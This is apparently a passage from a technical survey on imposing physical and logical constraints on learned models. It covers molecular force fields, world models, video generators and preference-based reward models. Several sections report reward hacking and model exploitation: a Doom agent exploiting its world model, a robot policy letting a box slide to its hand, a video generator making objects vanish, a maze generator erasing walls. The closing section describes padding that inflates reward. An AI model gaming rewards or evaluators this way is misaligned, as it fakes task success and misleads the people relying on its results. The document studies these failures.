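When data are sparse, even a constraint that determines little can be valuable. Suppose someone reads both tank gauges n times and averages each gauge's readings. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the expected total squared error of the two averages is 2σ²/n. Projecting the averages onto the correct total reduces this to σ²/n, the same as taking twice as many readings. But the absolute reduction shrinks as data accumulate. If σ is half a litre, the reduction is 0.05 litres² after 5 readings and 0.0005 litres² after 500. Semantic loss on handwritten digits and the equivariant model of rigid bodies also helped most when training examples were scarce.

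If the true total differs from 10 by δ, projection also adds a squared error of δ²/2, which more data cannot reduce. The constraint then helps only when n is less than 2σ²/δ². For a discrepancy of 0.1 litres, the limit is 50 readings, so the constraint would improve an estimate based on 20 readings but worsen one based on 200.

Known equations can also supply extra training material. In *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, Ma, Momeni Zadeh and colleagues (2026) train networks to simulate physical systems using examples from both the full equations and simplified forms of them. They report that the networks need less data and make smaller errors, including in unfamiliar conditions. Because the method conveys the physics through training examples, it encourages correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

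### Imposing the whole governing equation

A conservation law leaves most of the answer undetermined, but a differential equation with its starting and boundary conditions usually determines it completely. The equivalent in the tank example would be adding the rule that the second tank holds 6 litres more than the first. Only (2, 8) satisfies both rules, so projection would turn any prediction into (2, 8).

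Wei and colleagues apply this idea in a method called NOVA. A network computes a set of patterns, called features, and its final layer adds them up with adjustable weights. For each new problem, NOVA keeps the features and recalculates the weights so that the sum satisfies the equation and its conditions as closely as possible. This step requires no data, and software can solve it directly, without a long training run.

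A known equation can select the right answer only if the network's features can represent it. Take the convection equation for a wave that starts as sin x and moves at a speed of 30, and a network with two features, sin(x − 20t) and sin(x − 30t), with weights a and b. The residual is 10a cos(x − 20t), which must be zero, and matching the starting pattern requires a + b = 1. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 satisfies both conditions exactly. If the wave moves at a speed of 40 instead, the residual is zero only if both weights are zero, which contradicts a + b = 1.

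NOVA therefore also searches for a suitable network. In one experiment it tried 200 designs, trained each one briefly and compared their accuracy after recalculating the weights. The design with the lowest training loss did significantly worse than the one NOVA selected, even with the equation imposed.

Wei and colleagues tested NOVA on equations for two reacting chemicals that spread through a surface. They trained it on examples that started from random noise, then tested it on unfamiliar cases that started from geometric patterns. NOVA's typical error rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two networks trained purely on data grew by orders of magnitude. Across problems that also included heat flow, mixing and fluid motion, NOVA's errors in unfamiliar conditions were 5 to 150 times lower than those of data-driven models. The researchers also used NOVA to guide the design of fluid-handling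 chips after training it on only 45 examples.

These are the most favourable results for constraints in unfamiliar conditions, but only the constrained networks received the equation for the new problem, which contains far more knowledge than a conservation law. Nobody can write an equation that covers everything in a kitchen where a robot is working.

Rules can also help when they are applied only during training. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) trains language models on physics problems with rewards for setting up the problem correctly and respecting physical laws, then removes the checker. On a harder set of olympiad problems, the trained model scored 15.2 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for a model trained with ordinary rewards for correct answers. A smaller model improved from 4.5 to 11.3 per cent. The method also raised scores on a mathematics competition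 by 10 points. The laws of physics don't apply there, so part of the benefit must come from more careful reasoning in general. The larger model still got about 85 per cent of the harder test wrong, so it isn't reliable.

### Weak baselines

Anyone who has the full governing equation could also use a conventional numerical solver, which isn't limited to a training range. A fair test of a method like NOVA is therefore whether it is faster than a good solver at the same accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found that 60 of 76 papers (79 per cent) claiming to beat a standard numerical method on equations related to fluids used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison that is too easy to beat. For example, a network looks fast beside a solver running at much higher accuracy than the network can reach. They also found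 widespread reporting biases, which leave negative results underreported.

Their count covers comparisons with solvers, not between constrained and unconstrained networks, but the early tests of Hamiltonian networks and the battery experiments with unscaled inputs had similar problems. The size of the improvement in the warm-climate test also depends on the baseline. With rescaled inputs, the error was about a fifth of the ordinary network's but more than half that of linear regression, a much simpler model that also outperformed the ordinary network.

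## Do small violations matter when the model is used?

A violation too small to notice in one prediction can grow in two ways when other software uses the model. First, violations in the same direction add up over repeated predictions. If a model of the two tanks loses 0.01 litres at every step, all 10 litres are gone after 1,000 steps. If it gains or loses 0.01 litres at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total after 1,000 steps is typically off by only about 0.3 litres.

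The other way is optimisation, which favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score from a set of equally good plans, and the model's error on each score is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With the same model, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by 1.5 on average when it has 10 plans to choose from, and by 3.2 when it has 1,000.

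### Forces that do not come from an energy

The clearest evidence about repetition comes from molecular simulation. The software computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms by a tiny step, and repeats this up to millions of times. In nature, the forces follow from a potential energy V that depends on the positions of all the atoms. The force on atom i, at position rᵢ, is the downhill slope of that energy:

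fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ

If the atoms move and return to their starting positions, V returns to its starting value, so the forces have done no net work. Forces with this property are called conservative.

A network can output V, from which automatic differentiation gives forces that are conservative by construction. It can also output the forces directly, as the molecular models in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's scaling study do. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that differentiation makes a model two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train. Direct models sometimes also have lower reported errors on benchmarks, which *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) attributes to the freedom to fit forces and energies separately.

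Bigi and colleagues measure how far a model's forces are from conservative with the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how each component of force changes with each coordinate. If the forces are slopes of V, the entries of J are second derivatives of V. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so J must be symmetric. Moving atom 1 changes the force on atom 2 exactly as much as the same movement of atom 2 changes the force on atom 1. The measure is

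λ = ‖J − Jᵀ‖ / (2‖J‖)

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part.

Even a small λ can matter. Suppose a particle of unit mass moves in a plane under the force (−x − 0.004y, −y + 0.004x), which combines a spring's pull towards the centre with a slight anticlockwise push. Here λ is 0.004. A particle circling anticlockwise at radius 1 has a total energy of 1, and the push adds about 0.025 in the first circuit. The gains compound, so the energy doubles after about 28 circuits. A particle circling clockwise loses energy at the same proportional rate, but the average energy of the two still rises because the losses shrink as the gains grow.

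### Water that heats itself

Bigi and colleagues trained conservative and direct versions of the same architecture on liquid water. The direct version's force errors were about 30 per cent larger. Its λ was only 0.004, compared with 0.015 for ORB, a widely used general-purpose direct model. They then simulated water in isolation, where the total energy should stay constant. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with conservative forces, but rose at about 7,000 billion degrees per second with direct forces.

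That rate amounts to 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). With a typical step of half a femtosecond, the water warms by 0.0035 degrees per step, too little to notice in a one-step test. But it would go from room temperature to boiling point in about 10 picoseconds, and useful simulations often run for a thousand picoseconds or more. ORB, which had no special training on water, heated it about ten times as fast.

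The low λ also hides larger violations between distant atoms. These atoms interact weakly, but for those pairs the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian was almost as large as the whole. Errors in these interactions can distort slow, collective movements, which researchers often want to study.

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature at a target, so it could in principle remove the extra heat. The table shows how far the average temperature was from the target of 300 kelvin (27 °C). A shorter response time means a stronger thermostat.

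| Forces | Thermostat | Response time (femtoseconds) | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Local | 1,000 | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| Direct | Local | 100 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Direct | Local | 10 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Direct | Global | 10 | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Conservative | Global | 10 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Direct, corrected every eighth step | Global | 10 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

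A local thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately. At its strongest setting it corrected the temperature, but the friction made molecules diffuse about 5 times more slowly. The simulation then has to run much longer to sample the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. The simulation also gives wrong rates for any process being studied.

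A global thermostat rescales the total kinetic energy and barely disturbs the motion. It held the average temperature close to the target, but the oxygen atoms were too hot and the hydrogen atoms too cold. With ORB, their temperatures differed by more than 100 degrees. Bigi and colleagues also tried adjusting the velocities to keep the total energy constant, which stopped the runaway heating but left large distortions. Like projection in the two-tank example, both fixes correct a total without ensuring that its parts are right.

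Other violations in the same models are easier to fix. The forces on an isolated group of atoms should add up to zero, and software can enforce this by subtracting the average force from each atom. Earlier work found that models can learn rotational symmetry from data augmentation with little effect on simulated properties, but they cannot learn energy conservation this way because it does not correspond to any transformation of the input. Training could in principle penalize the asymmetry of J, but computing J exactly takes up to 3N evaluations for N atoms. Relying on data is therefore much easier to justify for rotational symmetry than for energy conservation.

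### Direct forces with a conservative correction

Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. They first train the model to predict forces directly, which takes little compute, and then fine-tune its energy output until the slopes of that energy match the true forces. In their tests, this gave the accuracy of a conservative model with much less training time.

The finished model can produce both kinds of force. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step. At every eighth step it also computes the conservative forces and applies the difference, scaled up to cover all eight steps. If conservative forces take twice as long to compute as direct ones, the simulation should in theory take 1 + (2 − 1)/8 = 1.125 times as long as one using direct forces alone. In practice it was about 20 per cent slower, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative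 simulation (last row of the table).

The correction may need additional stabilizing techniques in other systems. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) uses a similar scheme and adds several, including extra friction on hydrogen atoms and a procedure that rewinds the simulation when the two kinds of force disagree. For some tasks, direct forces may be enough without the correction. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gives the example of relaxing a structure towards a low-energy arrangement, although the search is not guaranteed to converge.

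Stability depends on more than conservative forces. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) compared two training stages of one architecture and found that energy drifted more than a hundred times faster at the earlier stage. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal such differences. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) ranked a series of fine-tuned models by force error on held-out data and by a set of physical checks, and found that the two rankings were nearly opposite. The physical checks better predicted which models survived a long simulation.

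### Correcting an energy that a world model has learned

In a molecular model, researchers know what a violation looks like. In a world model trained on video, nobody knows in advance which combination of latent variables represents energy, if any does. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked for one. He trained DreamerV3's world model on video of a frictionless pendulum, froze it, and searched for a function C of its internal state that minimises

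(average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

A conserved quantity stays constant within each trajectory but differs between trajectories, so its ratio is close to zero. The candidates were polynomials of degree up to four in 12 coordinates of the internal state.

The search used no physical measurements, yet C's correlation with the true energy was between 0.967 and 0.975 in three separately trained models. This correlation is weak evidence, because the same search reached 0.908 in an untrained model. A better test was to train the models on a pendulum with friction, which has no conserved energy, and the search then found nothing comparable to C.

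C stayed almost constant as long as the model received a real frame at every step, but drifted when the model ran on its own predictions. Bao corrected the internal state z after every predicted step:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C / ‖∇C‖²

C₀ is the initial value of C, and ∇C is the gradient of C. With α = 1, this is the linearised projection step from *HardNet++*. Bao tested values of α up to 0.4, which correct only part of the drift at each step.

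At the strongest setting, the error in the predicted video over 50 steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three models. Random constraints applied in the same way usually raised the error, with a median increase of 53.9 per cent. But in one model, 7 of 20 random constraints reduced the error, one of them by 21.9 per cent. Bao fitted C and tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories, so the gain on new videos may be smaller.

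The drift did occur, but correcting it removed only about 3 per cent of the error. This may be partly because a prediction can have the right energy and still have the wrong position, as Gruver and colleagues' analysis implies. The experiment had no actions, collisions or interacting objects, so it doesn't show how much the correction would help a robot.

A test on a simulated walking figure found a violation that matters more for control. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) found that heights and vertical speeds in DreamerV3's rollouts were about 180 times as inconsistent with each other as in real physics over 16 steps. Making the floor slippery cut the walker's actual reward from about 650 to 200, but the imagined rollouts did not reflect the change, even though the model had received five observations from the slippery floor. A policy trained inside this model would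 therefore get little training signal to walk differently.

### When an optimiser finds the errors

The best-known early example of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a version of the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play to predict the next frame in compressed form and whether the player would die, then trained an agent entirely inside the model.

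In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or extinguished fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which made its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
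| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. This is not a clean example of exploitation, because the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of a search for errors. A rule that fireballs keep moving until they hit something would have prevented that trick, but it would not have made the monsters fire.

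Exploitation also occurs in recent robot models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy meant to make a humanoid robot grab a box instead learned to keep the hand at a distance while the box slid towards it in the world model. The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and fine-tuned the model on the results, which removed the error. This remedy needs no stated constraint, because the policy's behaviour reveals where the model needs more data. However, it requires real trials with policies known to be faulty, and another round of training could turn up a new error.

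More intensive search makes the problem worse. *DexWAC* (2026) trains policies for robot hands in a world model adapted with only 50 real trajectories per task. Choosing the best of several proposed actions amplified errors in the model's value estimates. Even so, a standard reinforcement learning method raised the average success rate from 65.5 to 67.75 per cent, so an exploitable model can still be useful.

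*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. It suggests that short predictions and replanning after every step prevented exploitation, because each new observation corrects the model before its errors build up.

Another defence limits training to imagined states that the model is likely to predict well. MOReL, a method from 2020, ends an imagined episode when the model is too uncertain about a transition, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The uncertainty threshold is hard to choose. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict threshold discards useful experience, while a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict. A physical constraint could complement this defence by rejecting impossible predictions that the model makes confidently.

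### Energy accounting in PH-Dreamer

*PH-Dreamer* (Luan and Shi, 2026) adds port-Hamiltonian energy accounting to two places in R2-Dreamer, an agent from the same family as DreamerV3.

The first is in the latent state, where a learned projection turns part of the state into a short vector x, and a port-Hamiltonian model predicts the next x from the current one and the action. Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the x obtained from the next latent state. Luan and Shi block the penalty's gradient from reaching the rest of the world model, so that it does not distort features the model has already learned. According to their equations, the penalty trains only the projection and the port-Hamiltonian model. The ordinary network still produces the imagined rollouts, so it is unclear how energy accounting could make them more physical. Luan and Shi also report that x occupies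 a 4 to 8 per cent smaller volume, by a logarithmic measure, than with R2-Dreamer. But the penalty trains the projection that produces x, so the smaller volume is little evidence about the rollouts.

The second place is outside the latent state, where a separate network estimates the robot's energy from its recent joint angles and predicts how an action will change it. Training then freezes the world model and penalizes the policy for actions that change the energy a lot or abruptly. These penalties encode a preference for economical, smooth movement. No law of physics requires a robot to save energy, so they don't make the world model's predictions more faithful.

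Luan and Shi argue that their method brings imagined rewards closer to real ones. The table gives averages over six simulated control tasks. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two rewards.

| Agent | Real reward | Imagined reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH-Dreamer | 789.2 | 738.9 | 50.3 |
| R2-Dreamer | 762.5 | 702.5 | 60.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 735.1 | 689.1 | 46.0 |
| DreamerPro | 679.9 | 648.9 | 41.0 |

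PH-Dreamer has the highest real reward and a smaller gap than R2-Dreamer, but two older agents have even smaller gaps. On two of the six tasks, PH-Dreamer's gap is slightly larger than R2-Dreamer's.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the real reward is the best result from several training runs, while the imagined reward is an average over runs. Part of each gap is therefore the difference between a best run and a typical one. Model exploitation would make imagined rewards too high, but PH-Dreamer's are lower than the real ones on every task. That could mean no exploitation took place, or that comparing a best run with an average hides it.

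The ablations remove one component at a time and measure only energy use and jerk, which is how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Energy use | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 122.1 | 44.1 |
| Latent energy model only | 121.8 | 43.6 |
| Policy penalties only | 117.5 | 40.2 |
| Both | 112.6 | 39.9 |

The latent energy model makes almost no difference by itself. The policy penalties, which target energy use and smoothness, account for nearly all the reduction in jerk. Adding the latent model to them lowers energy use by a further 4 per cent, which is hard to explain if the latent model's gradient never reaches the rest of the system. This drop could be due to chance, since there are no figures for the variation between runs. No ablation reports task rewards or the gap between imagined and real rewards, so the evidence doesn't show that energy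 accounting reduces exploitation.

### Rewarding a video generator for constant acceleration

NewtonRewards uses a physical rule as the reward itself. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly through the air, or slide up or down a ramp, all with constant acceleration. They then trained it further with two reward terms.

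Velocity isn't directly available in a video, so the first term uses optical flow, an estimate by another network of how far each part of the image moves between frames. If the acceleration is constant, the velocity changes by the same amount at every step, so

v(t + 1) − 2v(t) + v(t − 1) = 0

For speeds of 2, 5 and 8 pixels per frame, the left-hand side is 8 − 10 + 2 = 0. If the object stops accelerating, so that the speeds are 2, 5 and 5, the left-hand side is 5 − 10 + 2 = −3. Training penalises the square of this residual, which discourages jerky motion.

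The second term compares the generated clip with a simulated clip of the same scene. A pretrained video network turns each frame into a list of features, and training penalises differences between the two clips' features. Le and colleagues call this a mass conservation reward, reasoning that an object's appearance often indicates its material and therefore its mass. In practice, the term keeps the object in the video. It doesn't measure mass, since a hollow ball and a solid one can look identical.

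| Training | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewards | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 | 0.102 |
| Both terms | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 | 0.071 |
| Acceleration term only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| Appearance term only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 | not reported |

Using both terms reduced every error by 6 to 12 per cent. The improvement also held for conditions outside the training range, such as greater heights and steeper ramps. The acceleration error there fell by 16 per cent to 5.16, but it was still much higher than within that range.

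When the reward had only the acceleration term, objects slowed down or vanished. Le and colleagues call this reward hacking, because an object that never moves has a residual of zero. Yet this version has the lowest acceleration error in the table, probably because jerky motion produces large false accelerations, so a nearly motionless object scores better than one that falls unevenly. The evaluation therefore has the same weakness as the reward, and the failure is visible only in the average speed and the videos.

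The acceleration term may even favour stillness over correct motion. The published formula compares the flow at each pixel across successive frames. If a small ball passes over a pixel, the flow there might be 0, then 5, then 0, which gives a residual of −10 even if the ball moves correctly. If the software follows this formula, the term penalises movement itself. With both terms, the average speed still fell by 30 per cent. Le and colleagues do not give the speed or residual for the simulated reference clips, so it's unclear whether the original videos were too fast or the new ones are too slow.

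Other errors also satisfy the acceleration rule. Speeds of 8, 5 and 2 give a residual of zero, and so does an object that falls with half the correct gravity or accelerates upwards. Only the appearance term discourages these errors, by comparing the video with a correct one. Someone therefore has to simulate every training scene, which makes the method less general than a rule that needs no reference. The acceleration rule is also wrong for collisions. If a ball falls at 8 and then 11 pixels per frame and bounces up at 9, the residual is −9 − 22 + 8 = −23, so the reward would discourage a correct bounce.

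A generator might also learn to produce textures that mislead the optical-flow network without making the motion more realistic. This probably doesn't explain the gains from using both terms, since Le and colleagues measured the errors with a different network, which traces the object's outline. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Video Generation Models* that proxy measures and learned evaluators can bias video training.

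*Wan-R1* (2026) trains a video generator to solve mazes. One part of its reward tracks the path of the moving object, and another penalises walls that change or disappear. Without the second part, the generator could get the object to the exit by erasing a wall.

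## What can be enforced in a reward model learned from preferences

Le and colleagues could write their reward for a falling object as an equation. Nobody has an equation for essay quality, so a reward model has to learn it from comparisons. But people know a few properties of the correct scores in advance. Swapping two answers shouldn't change which one wins, padding shouldn't improve an answer, and an answer that every rater prefers should score higher. Developers can guarantee the first property through the form of the model. The others are harder to guarantee because they depend on the content of the text or on how training combines the views of many raters.

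### Order of presentation

The order of two answers can't affect a Bradley–Terry model, but many developers instead use a judge, a language model that reads both answers together and picks the better one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why order affects a judge. Language models encode each word's position and interpret the word using only those before it, so the judge reads the second answer in light of the first but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but the judge's outputs still depend heavily on the order.

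*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was within 0.002 of one half, while Qwen 3 8B's was off by 0.192. Reasoning models generally had less position bias than small, cheap models, but of three predicted in the paper to be off by less than 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

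This measure can miss inconsistency, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can still pick each position half the time. Counting the verdicts that fail to reverse when the answers are swapped catches these cases, and gives worse results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found failure rates of 25 to 76 per cent in three lightweight models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, eight judges had an average failure rate of 31 per cent, and the lowest was 24. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset of long texts.

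The direction of the bias also varies. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) says judges tend to prefer the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second in some models. On a collection of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs when their order was swapped. It chose the second position in both orders for 794 of them and the first position in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicts, split much more evenly. A fixed correction that suits one judge would be wrong for another, so *BayesJudge* uses the swapped pairs to estimate a separate position effect for each judge.

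A simpler fix is to run the judge in both orders and average. If J(a, b) is the judge's probability that the first of two answers is better, the corrected probability is

P(a preferred to b) = ½ [J(a, b) + 1 − J(b, a)]

Suppose the judge prefers a with probability 0.7 when a comes first, and prefers b with probability 0.6 when b comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b. The two averages always add up to 1, so this is a hard constraint, but it takes twice the computation. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses a stricter rule and counts a win only when both orders agree, which discards evidence about close pairs. Neither rule makes the judge accurate. If a judge always picks the second answer, averaging gives both answers in every pair a probability of one half, which is consistent but doesn't show which answer is better.

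### A cycle that no set of scores can represent

Transitivity is the opposite case, because a single score r enforces it whether or not the raters' preferences are transitive. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

The best a Bradley–Terry model can do is give all three answers the same score. At that point it predicts 1/2 for every comparison. A's wins over B push its score up with a strength of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and its losses to C push it down equally hard. The same holds for B and C, and because the loss is convex, no other scores do better. The log loss is −ln(1/2) = 0.693. A model that could predict 2/3 for each comparison would have a loss of

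−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637

More data won't close this gap.

Zhang and colleagues proposed the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles and is still independent of order. It turns each answer into a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer has two coordinates and the log-odds that a beats b are

s(a, b) = λ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping a and b flips the sign of s for any coordinates, as it does for a difference of scores. The model scales each answer's coordinates to unit length, so every answer lies on a circle and s is λ times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from a to b. The model therefore favours each answer over those in the half-circle anticlockwise from it. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and λ is 0.8, each comparison in the cycle has log-odds of 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.693, or a probability of 2/3, so the model reaches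 the attainable loss of 0.637.

The full model uses several pairs of coordinates and computes a λ for each pair from the prompt. It processes each answer once, so comparing ten answers takes ten runs. A judge that reads two answers at a time needs 45 runs to compare every pair, or 90 if it reads each pair in both orders.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles built from a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which slightly understates them. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67 per cent if the comparisons are equally common. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results were above 61 per cent.

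On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model scored 82.3 per cent and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9 when both used a 2-billion-parameter language model. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, since the benchmark mostly involves choosing the better of two answers, and two answers can't form a cycle. The extra coordinates may instead make the model easier to fit.

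Allowing cycles can also make a clear winner impossible to represent. If a fourth answer, D, beats A, B and C, then all three must lie in the half-circle ahead of D, but answers that form a cycle never fit in one half-circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that representing both a cycle and a winner takes at least four coordinates, and that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle can't be represented together with an answer that beats all its members. This could matter when D is a safe answer and the others are unsafe in different ways.

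Their remedy adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic part

With λ at 0.8, the cyclic part can count against D by at most 0.8, so giving D a score of 1 and the others 0 guarantees that D wins every comparison, while A, B and C keep their cycle. Huang and colleagues report gains over both earlier models on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, though the gain they highlight is only 1.23 per cent.

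### Whether cycles are noise

If three answers are equally good and raters choose at random, comparing each pair once produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle in the data is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this reading for language-model judges, finding that inconsistency depends on how close the two answers are and that the comparisons behind most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking. Forcing transitivity on such data removes noise, just as projecting gauge readings onto a correct total does.

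Some cycles persist with more data because they come from disagreement between raters. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, although each rater is consistent. With repeated comparisons, the proportions would approach 1/2 if the cycle was noise and stay at 2/3 if it came from disagreement.

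Even when the disagreement is real, it isn't obvious that a model should represent the cycle. Separate scores for the three raters would preserve more information. A developer who has only the pooled comparisons could train a language model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the example, the model would give A, B and C equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this solution matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1980s. Standard reward modelling corresponds to a different rule, the Borda count, which ranks candidates by how often they win across all comparisons.

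### Respecting unanimous preferences

Fitting one reward to many raters is a form of voting, so researchers have tested it against economists' requirements for voting rules. One, Pareto optimality, requires a to score higher than b if every rater prefers a to b. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the reward to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so.

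Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that standard fitting can fail both. They assume that each answer has a fixed list of features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the example below, which uses the same idea as their proof, two-thirds of raters like formality and care twice as much about detail, and the rest only want less formality.

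| Answer | Formality | Detail | Value to two-thirds of raters | Value to the rest | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every rater prefers D to C, but the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks C higher. It gives formality a weight of 0.33 and detail a weight of 0.21, so D's lower formality reduces its reward by more than its greater detail raises it. The comparisons involving A and B determine these weights because those answers differ a lot from the others. C and D are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. The fit also fails the majority requirement. The majority's order is A, B, D, C, which a reward of formality plus twice the detail would reproduce.

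According to Ge and colleagues, the same failure can occur with any loss in a broad class of convex functions. Bradley–Terry does respect unanimity if every answer can have its own independent score. Making the reward model more flexible may not be enough, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums of features under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

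These proofs show which failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen. Large groups of human raters also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. An answer that is better than another on every principle should never score lower than it.

The alternative from Ge and colleagues first scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority, a voting rule called Copeland. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring answer that some weighted sum of features can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. In the example, the scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C, and the method returns the majority's ranking. The method satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that every rater's own ranking also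 comes from a weighted sum. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms current practice.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They write each unanimous or majority preference as a constraint that the preferred answer score higher by a small margin, and let individual answers deviate from the weighted sum where necessary. They break any cycle among the majority preferences by removing some of them, but never a unanimous one. They then optimise the weights to keep both the deviations and the number of reversed preferences small.

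They tested this on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Only the weights can score new answers, so the table shows the share of preferences that the weighted sum alone reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Constrained fit | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The improvement is large, but it was measured on the same preferences that the method used as constraints. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, such a close fit may not carry over to new statements.

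### Length and format

Requiring a reward to ignore length is an invariance constraint, like requiring a model to ignore rotation. It is difficult to enforce because no simple operation makes a text longer without changing anything else. Raters also often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and formatting among the surface features that training amplifies because they are easier to produce than real quality.

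A weak preference for longer answers can have a large effect on the reward. If raters choose a padded answer over the original 60 per cent of the time when the padding adds 100 words, the corresponding score difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reward keeps rising at this rate, padding a 100-word answer to 1,000 words adds 3.65 to its score, and the model would predict a 97 per cent chance that raters prefer the padded version.

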